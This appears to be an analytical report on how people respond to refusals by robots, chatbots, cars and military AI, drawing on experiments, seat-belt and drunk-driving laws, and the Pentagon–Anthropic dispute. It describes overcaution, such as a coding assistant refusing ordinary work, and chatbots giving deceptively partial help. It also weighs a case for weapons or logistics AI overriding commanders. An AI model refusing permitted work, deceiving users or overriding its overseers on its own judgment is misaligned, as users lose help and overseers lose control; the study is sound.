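This is weaker evidence about moral refusals than it may seem, because the robot appealed to sympathy and never claimed that knocking down the tower was wrong. Participants also lost nothing by sparing it. Most of those who saw the protests felt some discomfort about giving the order, but the more uncomfortable participants were not much more likely to spare the tower, as they should have been if sympathy was the reason. Some may have spared it because they concluded that the robot would not obey.

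Participants could also override the robot's refusal by repeating the order, so the study did not measure how many would have knocked the tower down themselves if the robot had kept refusing.

### The hint and the wallet

Briggs and colleagues expected people to judge a refusal by whether its tone suited the offence. To test this, Jackson and Williams showed 58 Americans videos in which a humanoid robot taught two people to play the board game Battleship. When one player left the room to take a phone call, the other asked the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent player's wallet for money.

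The robot refused either by asking a tactful question, such as "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?", or by rebuking the player and saying that the request was wrong. Each participant saw all four combinations.

| Request | Tactful question | Rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| A hint | No clear loss of liking | Clear loss of liking; much too harsh |
| A look in the wallet | No clear loss of liking; somewhat too mild | No clear loss of liking |

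People liked the robot less when it rebuked someone for a small offence, but not when it responded mildly to a serious one, even though they thought the mild response should have been harsher. Briggs and colleagues conclude that a robot should probably err on the side of tact when it can't tell how serious a request is.

However, the participants watched the robot rebuke someone else. A would-be thief is unlikely to enjoy being told off by a robot, even if observers do. Briggs and colleagues propose an experiment in which some participants give the improper command themselves.

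A follow-up with 118 people found that liking also depended on the robot's gender presentation. Men liked a male-presenting robot more after it gave strong refusals, but liked a female-presenting robot less after the same behaviour. Both robots gave the same rebuke for the same offence, so at least some of the men's annoyance was a reaction to the source of the refusal.

The right tone for advice also depends on the situation, one experiment found. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Zhang and Zhao in which 447 people in China chatted with either a warm or a formal chatbot and then read its view of a moral dilemma. People tended to trust the warm chatbot more when no lives were at stake. In life-and-death cases, they judged the formal one to have more moral capacity, particularly when it recommended accepting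 harm to one person to save more people.

### Orders from a chatbot

Reactance, the urge to restore a threatened freedom, may explain why a rebuke can backfire. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) asked 158 people to imagine they were about to do something unwise, such as eating a large pizza or watering plants with a hose. When they told a chatbot their plan, it replied in one of three styles. The direct chatbot told them what not to do and what to do instead. The polite one asked whether they had considered an alternative. The third seemed to let its disapproval slip out, then corrected itself and made a gentler suggestion.

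The direct chatbot provoked more reactance, measured through anger and a sense of threatened freedom, and left people less willing to follow its advice. The polite chatbot provoked the least reactance and was generally the most persuasive, but people found it dull. The chatbot with the slips was more surprising and funnier, and its persuasiveness fell between that of the other two.

Politeness may explain only part of the effect, because people may also have been reacting to unexplained orders. In Cox and colleagues' examples, the direct chatbot told people not to buy a larger television and to save their money, without giving a reason. Some of the polite messages included one, such as that a meal with vegetables would be healthier or that cycling would reduce the person's carbon footprint.

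It is also unclear whether people mind orders more from a more humanlike machine. Cox and colleagues cite work by Ghazali and others in which commanding advice about diet provoked more reactance as text on a screen than from a robot with facial or bodily cues. But Roubroeks and others found that a more humanlike adviser provoked more reactance when giving advice about sustainability, especially if its language was controlling.

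These experiments concern advice, and a refusal should provoke more reactance than advice does, unless the person has an easy alternative. Reminding people of their freedom may help. Carpenter and Pascual found that people complied more with a direct request if the speaker then told them they were free to decline. People also found this wording less threatening than even a polite request. The car cannot sincerely tell the racegoer that she is free to make it drive her to the races, but it could tell her that a taxi would take her.

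### Flat refusals, explanations and partial help

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways for a chatbot to refuse. The researchers gave 480 Americans questions that sounded harmless, such as a request for classic jokes, and told them to imagine either an innocent or a harmful reason for asking. For each question, the chatbot either answered in full, refused flatly, refused with an explanation, refused but offered something related, or gave partial help.

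The table shows how each kind of refusal compared with a full answer, in points on a seven-point scale. Full answers scored about 5.5 for both satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again.

| Response | How fully it seemed to comply | Satisfaction | Willingness to use again | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −4.18 | −3.45 | −2.98 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with an explanation | −3.39 | −2.68 | −2.19 | +2.31 |
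| Refusal with a redirection | −3.13 | −2.74 | −2.25 | +2.27 |
| Partial help | −1.34 | −1.41 | −1.21 | +1.11 |

Adding an explanation to a flat refusal recovered about a fifth of the lost satisfaction, and giving partial help recovered about three fifths. Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should concentrate on how a chatbot refuses. But the responses differed in how much they helped as well as in wording, and satisfaction closely followed how far the chatbot seemed to comply. People probably preferred partial help mainly because they got more of what they wanted, which would make the amount of help withheld more important than the phrasing of the refusal.

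Partial help can also be dishonest. The researchers designed these responses to be vague but appear cooperative, with no indication that the chatbot was holding anything back. Briggs and colleagues warn against robots that appear to accept a command but never carry it out, because this may be deceptive and people may lose trust when they find out. Participants in the chatbot study rated each response before trying to use the information, and they might have preferred an open refusal if they had later found the answer useless. A chatbot could avoid this problem by saying which part of the request it will not help with, but that might make partial help less popular.

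None of these refusals moralised, so the results do not show how users would rate a chatbot that called their request wrong. Participants did not rate whether they felt judged, and the closest measure is how bothered, hurt or distressed they felt. Compared with a full answer, this rating was 1.58 points higher after a flat refusal, 1.20 higher after a refusal with an explanation and only 0.26 higher after partial help. Explanations could mention that the information might enable harm, which hints at suspicion of the user, yet people found them less upsetting than a flat refusal. A calm reason may be much easier to accept than the robot's rebuke about the wallet.

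Explanations may lose their effect if people hear them too often. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 Americans a chatbot's responses to 18 factual questions. The chatbot refused to answer none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. Some refusals included a short explanation that it had found too little information or conflicting information.

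When a chatbot refused twice, explaining the refusals raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When it refused four times, explanations raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. The chatbot gave the same two explanations twice each across the four refusals, so people may have tired of the repetition more than of the refusals. A different, specific reason each time might satisfy them more.

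Participants were far less satisfied with a refusal than with an answer, even when the refusal was well explained. They preferred false answers to refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Sometimes admitting that it could not answer did not make the chatbot's other answers more trusted.

People strongly disliked these refusals even though they were due to a lack of knowledge, so some of the anger at a moral refusal may have nothing to do with morality. Nahar and colleagues cite work by Pasch, who found that users rated refusals on ethical grounds much lower than standard responses. To find out how much of that difference is due to the ethical grounds, researchers would need to compare ethical refusals with equally unhelpful refusals made for practical reasons.

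### When the user has a good reason to ask

A refusal may be reasonable for one user and pointless for another. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, one participant might ask for classic jokes as a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, while another might want jokes to use against particular groups. The chatbot did not know their purposes and could refuse both the same jokes, but only the humorist could complain that there was no good reason for the refusal.

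Participants' assigned purpose seemed to make almost no difference overall. It accounted for 0.04 per cent of the variation in their ratings of how ethically appropriate a response was, while the type of response accounted for about 22 per cent. However, a harmful purpose made people slightly less satisfied with a full answer and generally more satisfied with a refusal, and these opposite effects nearly cancel out in the overall figures.

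Zheng and colleagues interpret their results differently, and report that people with harmful purposes reacted more negatively to refusals. They base this on individual coefficients in a statistical model that also includes whether the chatbot had responded as it should. In this experiment, the purpose and the response together already determined that, so the coefficients are not meaningful separately. Adding up all those that apply to each combination gives a clearer picture:

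| Response | Extra satisfaction when the purpose was harmful | Extra ethical appropriateness when the purpose was harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | +0.66 | +1.08 |
| Refusal with an explanation | +0.62 | +0.64 |
| Refusal with a redirection | +0.21 | +0.30 |
| Partial help | −0.02 | −0.21 |

People were thus more tolerant of a flat refusal when they could see a good reason for it, even though the chatbot gave none. This supports the idea that a refusal is harder to accept when it seems unjustified, and the chatbot, the wording and the lack of an answer were the same in each case.

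The type of response still mattered more than the purpose. Satisfaction was 2.4 points higher with partial help than with a flat refusal among participants with innocent purposes, and 1.7 points higher among those with harmful ones. But participants were playing a role, and someone who really wanted to hurt people with a joke might be less understanding about a refusal.

### The coding assistant that told a user to do it himself

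In March 2025 a coding assistant told a user to write the code himself, and users found the refusal arbitrary. None of the five grounds for rejecting a command fits this refusal well. The request was within the assistant's role, which is to write code, and no obvious norm forbids getting help with code. If the assistant lacked the ability or the time, it could have said so instead of telling the user to do the work.

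The same refusal from a school's tutoring program would seem less arbitrary. A student might be just as annoyed, but would know that the program was there to teach and that the school had the right to decide how much help it gave. The coding assistant's user had not asked to be taught, so he could reasonably question both the reason for the refusal and the assistant's right to refuse, even if he accepted that people learn more by writing their own code.

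A consistent refusal can seem arbitrary too. Li and colleagues cite work by Pattison and others on "blind refusal", in which models decline to help people get round a rule whether the rule is just, unjust or absurd. Suppose a landlord forbids whistling in the kitchen, and a tenant asks a chatbot how to do it without being caught. The chatbot might refuse because people should follow the rules of their tenancy. Even if it treated every tenant in the building alike, she would still think the refusal absurd, because it ignored whether the rule was worth following.

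The chatbot could ask about the rule before deciding whether to help. But Briggs and colleagues cite evidence that a robot can have a bad influence on people if it asks for clarification of an improper command instead of refusing outright. A question may suggest that the robot would obey if it got the right answer. That could matter when someone wants to look in another person's wallet, though it hardly matters with a rule about whistling.

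## A car that will not go where it is told

The racegoer's car refused to take her to the racecourse on moral grounds, but a car could refuse the same trip for many other reasons. Suppose she already has a ticket and asks for the same trip each time, and only the car's reason for refusing changes. Her reactions in this thought experiment are guesses rather than data.

### Five reasons for the same refusal

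| Reason | Who decided | What she loses | How it could seem arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The road is icy | Engineers who set a safety limit | The race, since a taxi driver would probably refuse too | Inconsistent, if a neighbour's identical car makes the trip |
| The trip is illegal | A legislature | The race, and the choice of breaking the law at her own risk | Badly justified, if she thinks the ban is foolish |
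| The owner set a limit | Whoever owns the car, perhaps herself | The race, unless she takes a taxi | Unexplained, if someone else set the limit and never told her why |
| The manufacturer disapproves of racing | A company | The race, unless she takes a taxi, and some dignity | Chosen without standing |
| The car gives no reason | She cannot tell | The race, and any idea of how to solve the problem | Unexplained |

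Ice is the easiest reason for her to accept. She can check for it by looking out of the window, and she wants to arrive safely as much as the engineers want her to. If the council has gritted the road, she can tell the car, and a well-designed car would then set off.

A legal ban may annoy the driver more, but she knows who passed it and can vote against them. Even so, a car that enforces the law removes a choice that most laws leave people, which is to break the law and face the penalty. That choice matters to someone who needs to use a closed road to reach a hospital.

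An owner can limit where a car goes without giving a moral argument. If her employer owns the car and allows no leisure trips, she may think the employer is mean, but she would hardly deny its right to decide. She might even have set the limit in January to stop herself from gambling.

The manufacturer has a weaker claim to decide, because it has already sold her the car. She accepted the racing rule if she read about it in the brochure before buying, but not if it arrived in a later software update, which would weaken the manufacturer's claim further. The rule would also look inconsistent if the same car drove her to a steakhouse.

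When the car gives no reason, she will try to think of one. With frost on the windscreen, she would probably assume the road was icy. In bright sunshine, she might suspect a fault, a new law or the manufacturer, and she would not know who could help.

The most arbitrary refusals do not disrupt her plans the most. If the manufacturer's rule stopped the car, she could take a taxi to the races, but if the road were icy or the trip illegal, she probably couldn't. If people mainly resent the disruption, she should be angrier about the ice and the ban. Most people would probably be angrier with the manufacturer, which would suggest that its lack of standing bothers them more than a wasted ticket does. Researchers could test this by describing each of the five refusals to a different group and telling every group that no taxi was available.

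### The 1974 seat-belt interlock

American drivers have owned cars that would not start until they fastened their seat belts. In 1972 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began to require either automatic protection, such as air bags, or a light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if someone in the front was not wearing a belt. Nearly every carmaker chose the buzzer. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), drivers silenced it by knotting the belt or fastening it behind the seat.

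NHTSA responded by requiring an ignition interlock in 1974 model-year cars, starting 15 August 1973. The engine would start only if the driver was in the seat and the front belts were latched or pulled out more than four inches.

The interlock worked at first. In a 1975 study, Robertson reported belt use at 138 sites in and around six American cities:

| Model year and device | Drivers wearing a belt |
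|---|---|
| 1972, no reminder | 23% |
| 1972, light and buzzer | 25% |
| 1973, light and buzzer | 28% |
| 1974, interlock | 59% |

Belt use doubled, but four in ten drivers were still unbelted in cars designed not to start without a belt. A later NHTSA survey in 19 cities found that 67 per cent of people in interlock cars wore belts, and that the figure fell over time as motorists disconnected the device or found ways around it.

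NHTSA could have expected this from a trial in rental cars, the only study the Transportation Research Board found that the agency had funded before it imposed the interlock. Drivers wore belts on 23 per cent of trips in cars with no device, about half of trips in cars with a buzzer, and 56 per cent of trips in cars with both a buzzer and an interlock. Adding the interlock did not increase belt use significantly over buzzers alone, and a third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car.

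People are less likely to tamper with a rental car, which may be why buzzers worked in rentals but did almost nothing in privately owned cars. If so, the interlock did better on ordinary roads because it was harder to bypass, not because it persuaded anyone that belts were a good idea.

The device also sometimes kept a car from starting because a bag of groceries had set off the sensors in the passenger seat, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*. Carmakers provided a bypass button for such cases, but it sometimes failed. In some cars, drivers could defeat the interlock by unplugging a connector.

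Congress ended the requirement on 27 October 1974, about fourteen months after it took effect. Under the new law, which was still in the U.S. Code (2009), a safety standard could neither require an interlock nor accept one as a way to comply. The law also limited warning buzzers to eight seconds. Congress dropped the buzzer limit in 2012, but the current *Nonuse of safety belts* section of the U.S. Code still forbids a standard that requires an interlock.

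### What drivers disliked about it

The interlock is a popular example of reactance, and many drivers did feel controlled, according to the Marist Poll. But drivers had other reasons to dislike it. Only 11 to 14 per cent of Americans wore seat belts when it arrived, so it forced most drivers to do something they had chosen not to do. In a 1978 survey, infrequent users described belts as confining and uncomfortable, and many people who never wore them thought they were dangerous. These drivers disagreed with the advice itself as well as with the way the car enforced it.

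The same survey gives a reason to doubt that drivers objected to the machine in particular. Americans preferred automatic protection in new cars, by two to one, to policies that forced people to behave differently, whether through an interlock or a law with fines.

Even so, many Americans later accepted laws requiring seat belts. Most states passed one after 1984, and belt use rose from under 20 per cent in the 1970s to 75 per cent in 2002. It was highest, at 80 per cent, in states where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. The Transportation Research Board credits most of the increase to the laws and their enforcement. The laws lasted, whereas the earlier attempt to make cars enforce belt use had failed, but they also came a decade later, when belts were more comfortable.

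The reminder that replaced the interlock, a light and a chime lasting four to eight seconds, was too weak to make much difference. When NHTSA tested it in rental cars at Phoenix airport, 13.1 per cent of drivers with the reminder wore their belts, compared with 12.8 per cent without it. The same trial suggested that the most effective reminder would add a light that stayed on until the driver buckled up. People may still follow advice they are free to ignore if ignoring it takes some effort.

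### A speed limiter that gives way

The European Union uses milder pressure to reduce speeding. Since July 2024 it has required every new car sold there to have intelligent speed assistance, which identifies the speed limit from road signs, digital maps or both. When the car exceeds the limit, the system sounds a warning, vibrates, pushes back against the driver's foot or slows the car down, depending on the manufacturer's choice.

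Drivers can override all of these by pressing the accelerator. They can also switch the system off, though it comes back on the next time they start the car. EU law requires manufacturers to install the system but leaves drivers free to disregard it. Both the warnings and the stiff pedal are therefore advice, though the pedal takes some effort to ignore.

American drivers seem only somewhat more willing to accept a speed warning than a car that resists or limits their speed. In 2024 the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) surveyed about 1,800 drivers. More than 60 per cent found an audible and visual warning acceptable when they exceeded the speed limit. About half accepted a pedal that became harder to press or a car that restricted its own speed. These drivers were mostly judging a description, and the 1974 seat-belt interlock suggests that opinions can change once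 people have the car.

Letting drivers overrule a speed limiter also reduces its benefits. Lai and Carsten (2012), in *What benefit does Intelligent Speed Adaptation deliver?*, analysed British field trials of a system that drivers could overrule. The system reduced speeding, but drivers tended to overrule it on the roads where it was perhaps most needed, and those whose safety would have improved most were among the most likely to overrule it. A system that only advises may have the least effect on the people who disagree with it most.

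### The "kill switch" that does not exist yet

Congress had abolished the interlock, but in 2021 it passed a law to stop drunk driving that requires new cars to have technology that can "prevent or limit" driving if it detects impairment or too much alcohol in the driver's blood. The technology must be passive, meaning the driver does not have to do anything, such as blow into a tube. It might test the air in the car, scan the driver's fingertip or track eye movements.

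No car has to have it yet. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a February report to Congress, says the agency has found no product on the market that detects drunk drivers both passively and accurately. The law gave NHTSA until November 2024 to write a standard, with a possible extension of up to three years. In October 2026 the work was still at the pre-rule stage, according to The Blaze's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), and carmakers will generally have two to three years to comply after a final rule.

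Opponents in Congress have tried to stop the rule. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against removing its funding, but in June the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 27 for a spending bill that would block the money (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’*, 2026). Mothers Against Drunk Driving, which helped draft the 2021 law, complained that the amendment replaced a duty to regulate with a provision that the Transportation Secretary "may study" the technology (MADD, 2026).

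That block had not become law by late November. The government was running on temporary funding until 11 December, and the Senate had passed none of the spending bills for 2027, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). The 2021 mandate therefore remained in force, but carmakers had no standard to meet.

### Sober drivers and wrongful refusals

Critics object to a car that makes the decision, though hardly any of them defend drunk driving. Some of their objections are about mistakes. NHTSA notes that Americans make about 227 billion car trips a year, and that even a system with 99.9 per cent accuracy could make millions to tens of millions of errors.

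Taken literally, one error in every thousand trips would produce even more:

227 billion × 0.001 = 227 million

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Americans drove drunk 127 million times in 2020. If cars wrongly stopped sober drivers 227 million times a year, most refusals would be mistakes. NHTSA does not explain why its own range is lower, but it may be because drivers who have drunk nothing are easy to recognise. Even with 20 million wrongful refusals a year, about one refusal in seven would affect a sober driver.

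A sober driver would have good reason to call such a refusal arbitrary. It could as easily have happened to anyone else, and she would know the car was wrong but be unable to prove it. Thomas Massie, the Republican who led the January attempt, gave the example of a mother who swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbour's pet, and whose car then classifies her as impaired and shuts down. Fox News' *House GOP slammed by conservatives for joining Dems* quotes a post in which he asked, "how will you appeal your roadside conviction?"

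Reason's *All New Cars Could Have Mandatory Surveillance Tech* (2026) reports that Massie would prefer ignition interlocks for people convicted of drunk driving. An interlock can stop someone from driving just as firmly, but a court imposes it on a person who broke the law, after hearing the case, while the mandate would monitor everyone. His position fits the idea that people accept compulsion more readily from someone with a recognised right to decide.

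Other critics object to a power that the law does not grant. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, compared the mandate to Orwell's *1984* and described a "kill switch" that the government could control. The Blaze's column also criticizes the mandate, but it acknowledges that the law does not give the police or the government remote control of cars. Chris Swonger, who heads a trade association for distillers, called the kill-switch claim a scare tactic in The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers*. A refusal can seem illegitimate because people are wrong about who is behind it, so a car may need to tell its driver who made the rule as well as what the rule is.

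The public seems less hostile than the politicians. The American motoring association AAA's *Prevent Impaired Driving Advocacy Toolkit* (2026) describes high support for requiring the technology in all new cars. But people can support a rule against drunk driving while thinking only of other drivers, and they may change their minds when the technology stops them from driving their own car home.

### Approving of a car but not buying it

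A car that acts on moral principles could kill its passengers, as Rini's imagined car does by drowning them. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys, with 1,928 participants in total, about cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians.

In the first survey, 76 per cent thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved. In the second survey, only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

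People were much less keen to own such a car. Participants in another survey imagined riding with a family member and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median rating was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them for the greater good.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because each person would like everyone else to drive the car that saves more lives while riding in a safer one. The usual solution is a law that binds everyone equally, but participants did not want one. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without regulation and 21 if the government required cars to make the sacrifice. The researchers warn that such a law could lead to more deaths if self-driving cars are safer overall and the law discourages people from buying them.

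Most people in the first survey had endorsed the car's moral principle, so these participants were not rejecting it. Unfairness cannot fully explain their reluctance either, because the law would have applied to everyone. The remaining explanations are the risk to themselves and their families and the compulsion itself, which the surveys do not separate. Asking people about a law that required every car to protect its passengers would help to distinguish the two. If people disliked that law too, they would be objecting to the compulsion.

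Later research gives reasons to doubt that the pattern is stable. Martin, Kusev and van Schaik (2021), in *Autonomous vehicles: How perspective-taking accessibility alters moral judgments and consumer purchasing behavior*, argue that it depends on whose position the question makes people think of. People who considered the dilemma both as passengers and as pedestrians were more willing to buy the car that saves more lives. The approval may also be fragile. Gill (2020), in *Blame It on the Self-Driving Car*, found that people considered harm to a pedestrian more acceptable when a self-driving car made the choice than when they were driving, because they held the car responsible.

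De Freitas and colleagues (2020), in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, object that such scenarios are too contrived to guide engineering or policy. Real cars seldom face a clear choice between two certain deaths. But a rule that would almost never apply could still put buyers off, and the surveys measured that reluctance.

### Safety rules and moral disapproval

These cases suggest that compulsion changes behaviour more than mild advice does, as long as people cannot bypass or repeal it. The interlock doubled belt use before it lost its legal basis. The brief chime stayed in use for decades but had almost no effect. A persistent reminder or a stiff pedal may be a workable compromise, since it puts some pressure on drivers but leaves the decision to them.

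The comparison with a car programmed to refuse trips to horse races on moral grounds is weaker than it looks, because a driver could satisfy the interlock in two seconds and then go anywhere she liked. The racegoer could do nothing from her seat to make the car take her to the races. The precedents may therefore underestimate how much people would resent a moral refusal.

Safety systems can also make errors that everyone recognises. A blood test can show that the driver was sober, and NHTSA must write a test procedure that defines exactly what counts as a pass for manufacturers. There is no comparable test of the car's judgement about horse racing. The manufacturer could measure how consistently the car applied its rule, but not how often the rule gave the right answer, at least not in a way racegoers would accept.

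The most important difference is that the safety rules were made in public. NHTSA received more than 3,000 comments on the drunk-driving technology before it had proposed a rule, and drivers who hated the interlock could write to Congress, which had the power to abolish it. The racegoer has no such say in the car company's rule. Not every moral rule has to be private, since a legislature could ban trips to the races, and some safety rules are made privately by manufacturers. Volvo has limited its new cars to 180 kilometres an hour since 2020, although no law requires it to.

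Customers who dislike a private rule can buy a different car, which may be quicker than waiting for Congress to act. The risk of losing customers would probably discourage most manufacturers from refusing trips to the races. But that risk wouldn't protect the racegoer much if every manufacturer bought its driving software from the same supplier, or if the rule arrived in an update after she had paid for the car.

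## Military AI that declines to take part

A defence ministry that dislikes a supplier's moral rules can buy from someone else, but people could die if an AI stops cooperating during an operation. The Pentagon cited that danger in 2026 when it excluded Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, from its supply chain.

That dispute was about a company's limits on how customers may use its model. Such limits differ from an AI judging a whole war unjust or a weapon refusing a particular strike, though the cases are easy to confuse.

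| | Who decides | When the commander finds out | What the commander can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A logistics AI declines a war | The model, using values its developer trained into it | Possibly after the war has begun | Use human planners or another model |
| A weapon refuses a strike | The weapon's software | At the moment of attack | Use another weapon or call off the strike |
| A company limits the uses of its model | The company's executives | Before signing the contract | Buy from a competitor |

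### A weapon that refuses a strike

In *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) uses "refusal" for any case where a computer system rejects or departs from an instruction in order to serve a higher goal. Such refusal is already common, such as when a chatbot declines to count to a million. His military example is a weapon that is ordered to destroy a target but does not attack, because many civilians are nearby.

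A weapon that can refuse orders could stop an unlawful attack that a tired or angry officer had ordered. According to Holland Michel, many people already support the idea when they ask for failsafes or self-destruct features, though they don't call it refusal. Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order, which implies that weapons able to do so would be less objectionable.

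Holland Michel is more worried about what refusal does to the person giving the order. If a commander orders an unlawful strike and the drone refuses, the civilians survive, just as they would have if the commander had decided to spare them. But the commander did not choose to obey the law, and the drone removed the opportunity to choose. Holland Michel calls the result "some third thing", neither compliance nor noncompliance, and he expects the problem to grow as weapons get better at applying legal and moral rules.

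This argument does not show that the drone should have fired. The civilians presumably care more about surviving than about why the commander spared them, and investigators could still hold the commander responsible for giving the order. The greater danger may be that commanders whose weapons have never refused an order will check their targets less carefully if they expect the software to stop anything unlawful. Then nobody will have properly considered the strikes that the software allows.

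The software will also make mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of every 1,000 strike orders are unlawful. A weapon correctly refuses 9 of these, but it also wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the 990 lawful orders, or about 50. The share of refusals that are correct is then

9 ÷ (9 + 49.5) ≈ 0.15

Commanders who found that 85 per cent of refusals were mistaken would probably get used to overruling them, including the correct ones. The weapon might still be worth having, because wrongly refusing to bomb an empty depot causes a delay, while one correct refusal could save a family. But wrongly refusing to hit a missile launcher that is about to fire could lead to the deaths of many more people.

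An enemy could cause some of these mistakes on purpose. If a weapon will not fire on ambulances, the enemy can paint a red cross on an ammunition truck. Human pilots can fall for this too, but a trick that fools one copy of the software will probably fool every copy. The enemy could also make a school look like a barracks so that the weapon attacks when it should have refused.

Commanders can plan around a simple rule, such as never firing within 200 metres of a hospital. A model that weighs each case separately might make better judgements, but they would be harder to predict. The chatbots in van Nuenen's tests often changed their verdict when the same story was told from a different point of view, so a military model might also judge the same strike differently depending on whose point of view the targeting report reflects.

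### What a soldier may refuse

Soldiers in the United States and many other countries have a duty to disobey plainly unlawful orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners. This supports giving weapons some ability to refuse, because it seems odd to replace a soldier who must refuse such orders with a machine that can't.

The duty is narrow, however. Soldiers normally have to presume that an order is lawful, and they risk a court martial if they refuse and turn out to be wrong. That risk discourages careless refusals, and a drone faces no comparable risk. Soldiers can also explain themselves to an officer, who may know something they don't.

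The duty gives little support to an AI that declines to take part in a whole war. American soldiers have no general right to refuse deployment because they think a war is unjust. In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that exempted conscientious objectors from service only if they opposed all war, not just the war in Vietnam. A logistics AI that declined to support one invasion would be doing something the law did not allow human conscripts to do.

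There is still a case for letting military AI decline to take part. Governments have always needed many people to fight a war, and soldiers, clerks and railway workers have sometimes slowed one down by refusing to help. If software replaces these people and always obeys, that obstacle disappears. The argument is most persuasive when a government turns its army on its own voters, because its right to give orders is then in doubt too. It is less persuasive when parliament has approved the war and well-informed citizens disagree about it.

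An AI would also be badly placed to judge whether a war is just. The answer can depend on secret intelligence and on what diplomats have already tried, and the model may know about neither. Enemy propagandists would also have strong reason to feed it false information. If the model refused to take part, a brigade could lose every planner on the same day, rather than the one person it loses when a soldier refuses. If that happened after the troops had landed, they might run out of food and medicine while the war went on.

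### Limits in a contract

A company that limits the uses of its model avoids some of these dangers. The buyer can read the limits before signing and plan around them, so they don't come as a surprise in battle. The company may also know its product's weaknesses better than the buyer does, and it can state them without trying to control military decisions, as a manufacturer does when it says its helicopter cannot fly safely in a sandstorm.

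But a contract cannot settle every case in advance. Suppose it forbids fully autonomous weapons, and a human approves an area in which a drone then picks its own targets. If the company decides whether the drone counts as fully autonomous, it gains a say in military operations, but if the military decides, the limit may do little to restrain it.

A contractual limit restricts a customer less when the customer has alternatives, as with the racegoer's car. By 1 May 2026, the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

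### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

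Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these two limits.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary), ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. Six days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an email that the company based its limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's military expertise.

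Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The California court later pointed out that these threats conflict, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

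Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

The formal designation followed on 3 March. In an earlier order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted that the government had never before applied this label to an American company, and that the label was meant mainly for foreign spies, terrorists and other hostile groups. Talks were still under way on the morning of 4 March, when Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

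### Two laws and two rulings

The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company filed two lawsuits on 9 March. It won in California on 27 August and lost in the federal appeals court in Washington on 25 September, by two votes to one.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk, under the law in question | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
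| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Court struck down the designation | Designation stands |

The courts mostly disagreed about why the government had acted, because the two laws define a supply-chain risk differently. The Washington law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product in a way that disrupts how it works. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude "with noble intentions". On his reading, training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation even if the company does it openly. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that this reading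 stretched "manipulate" beyond what Congress meant.

After the ruling, a spokesperson told the news site MeriTalk that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, arguing that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

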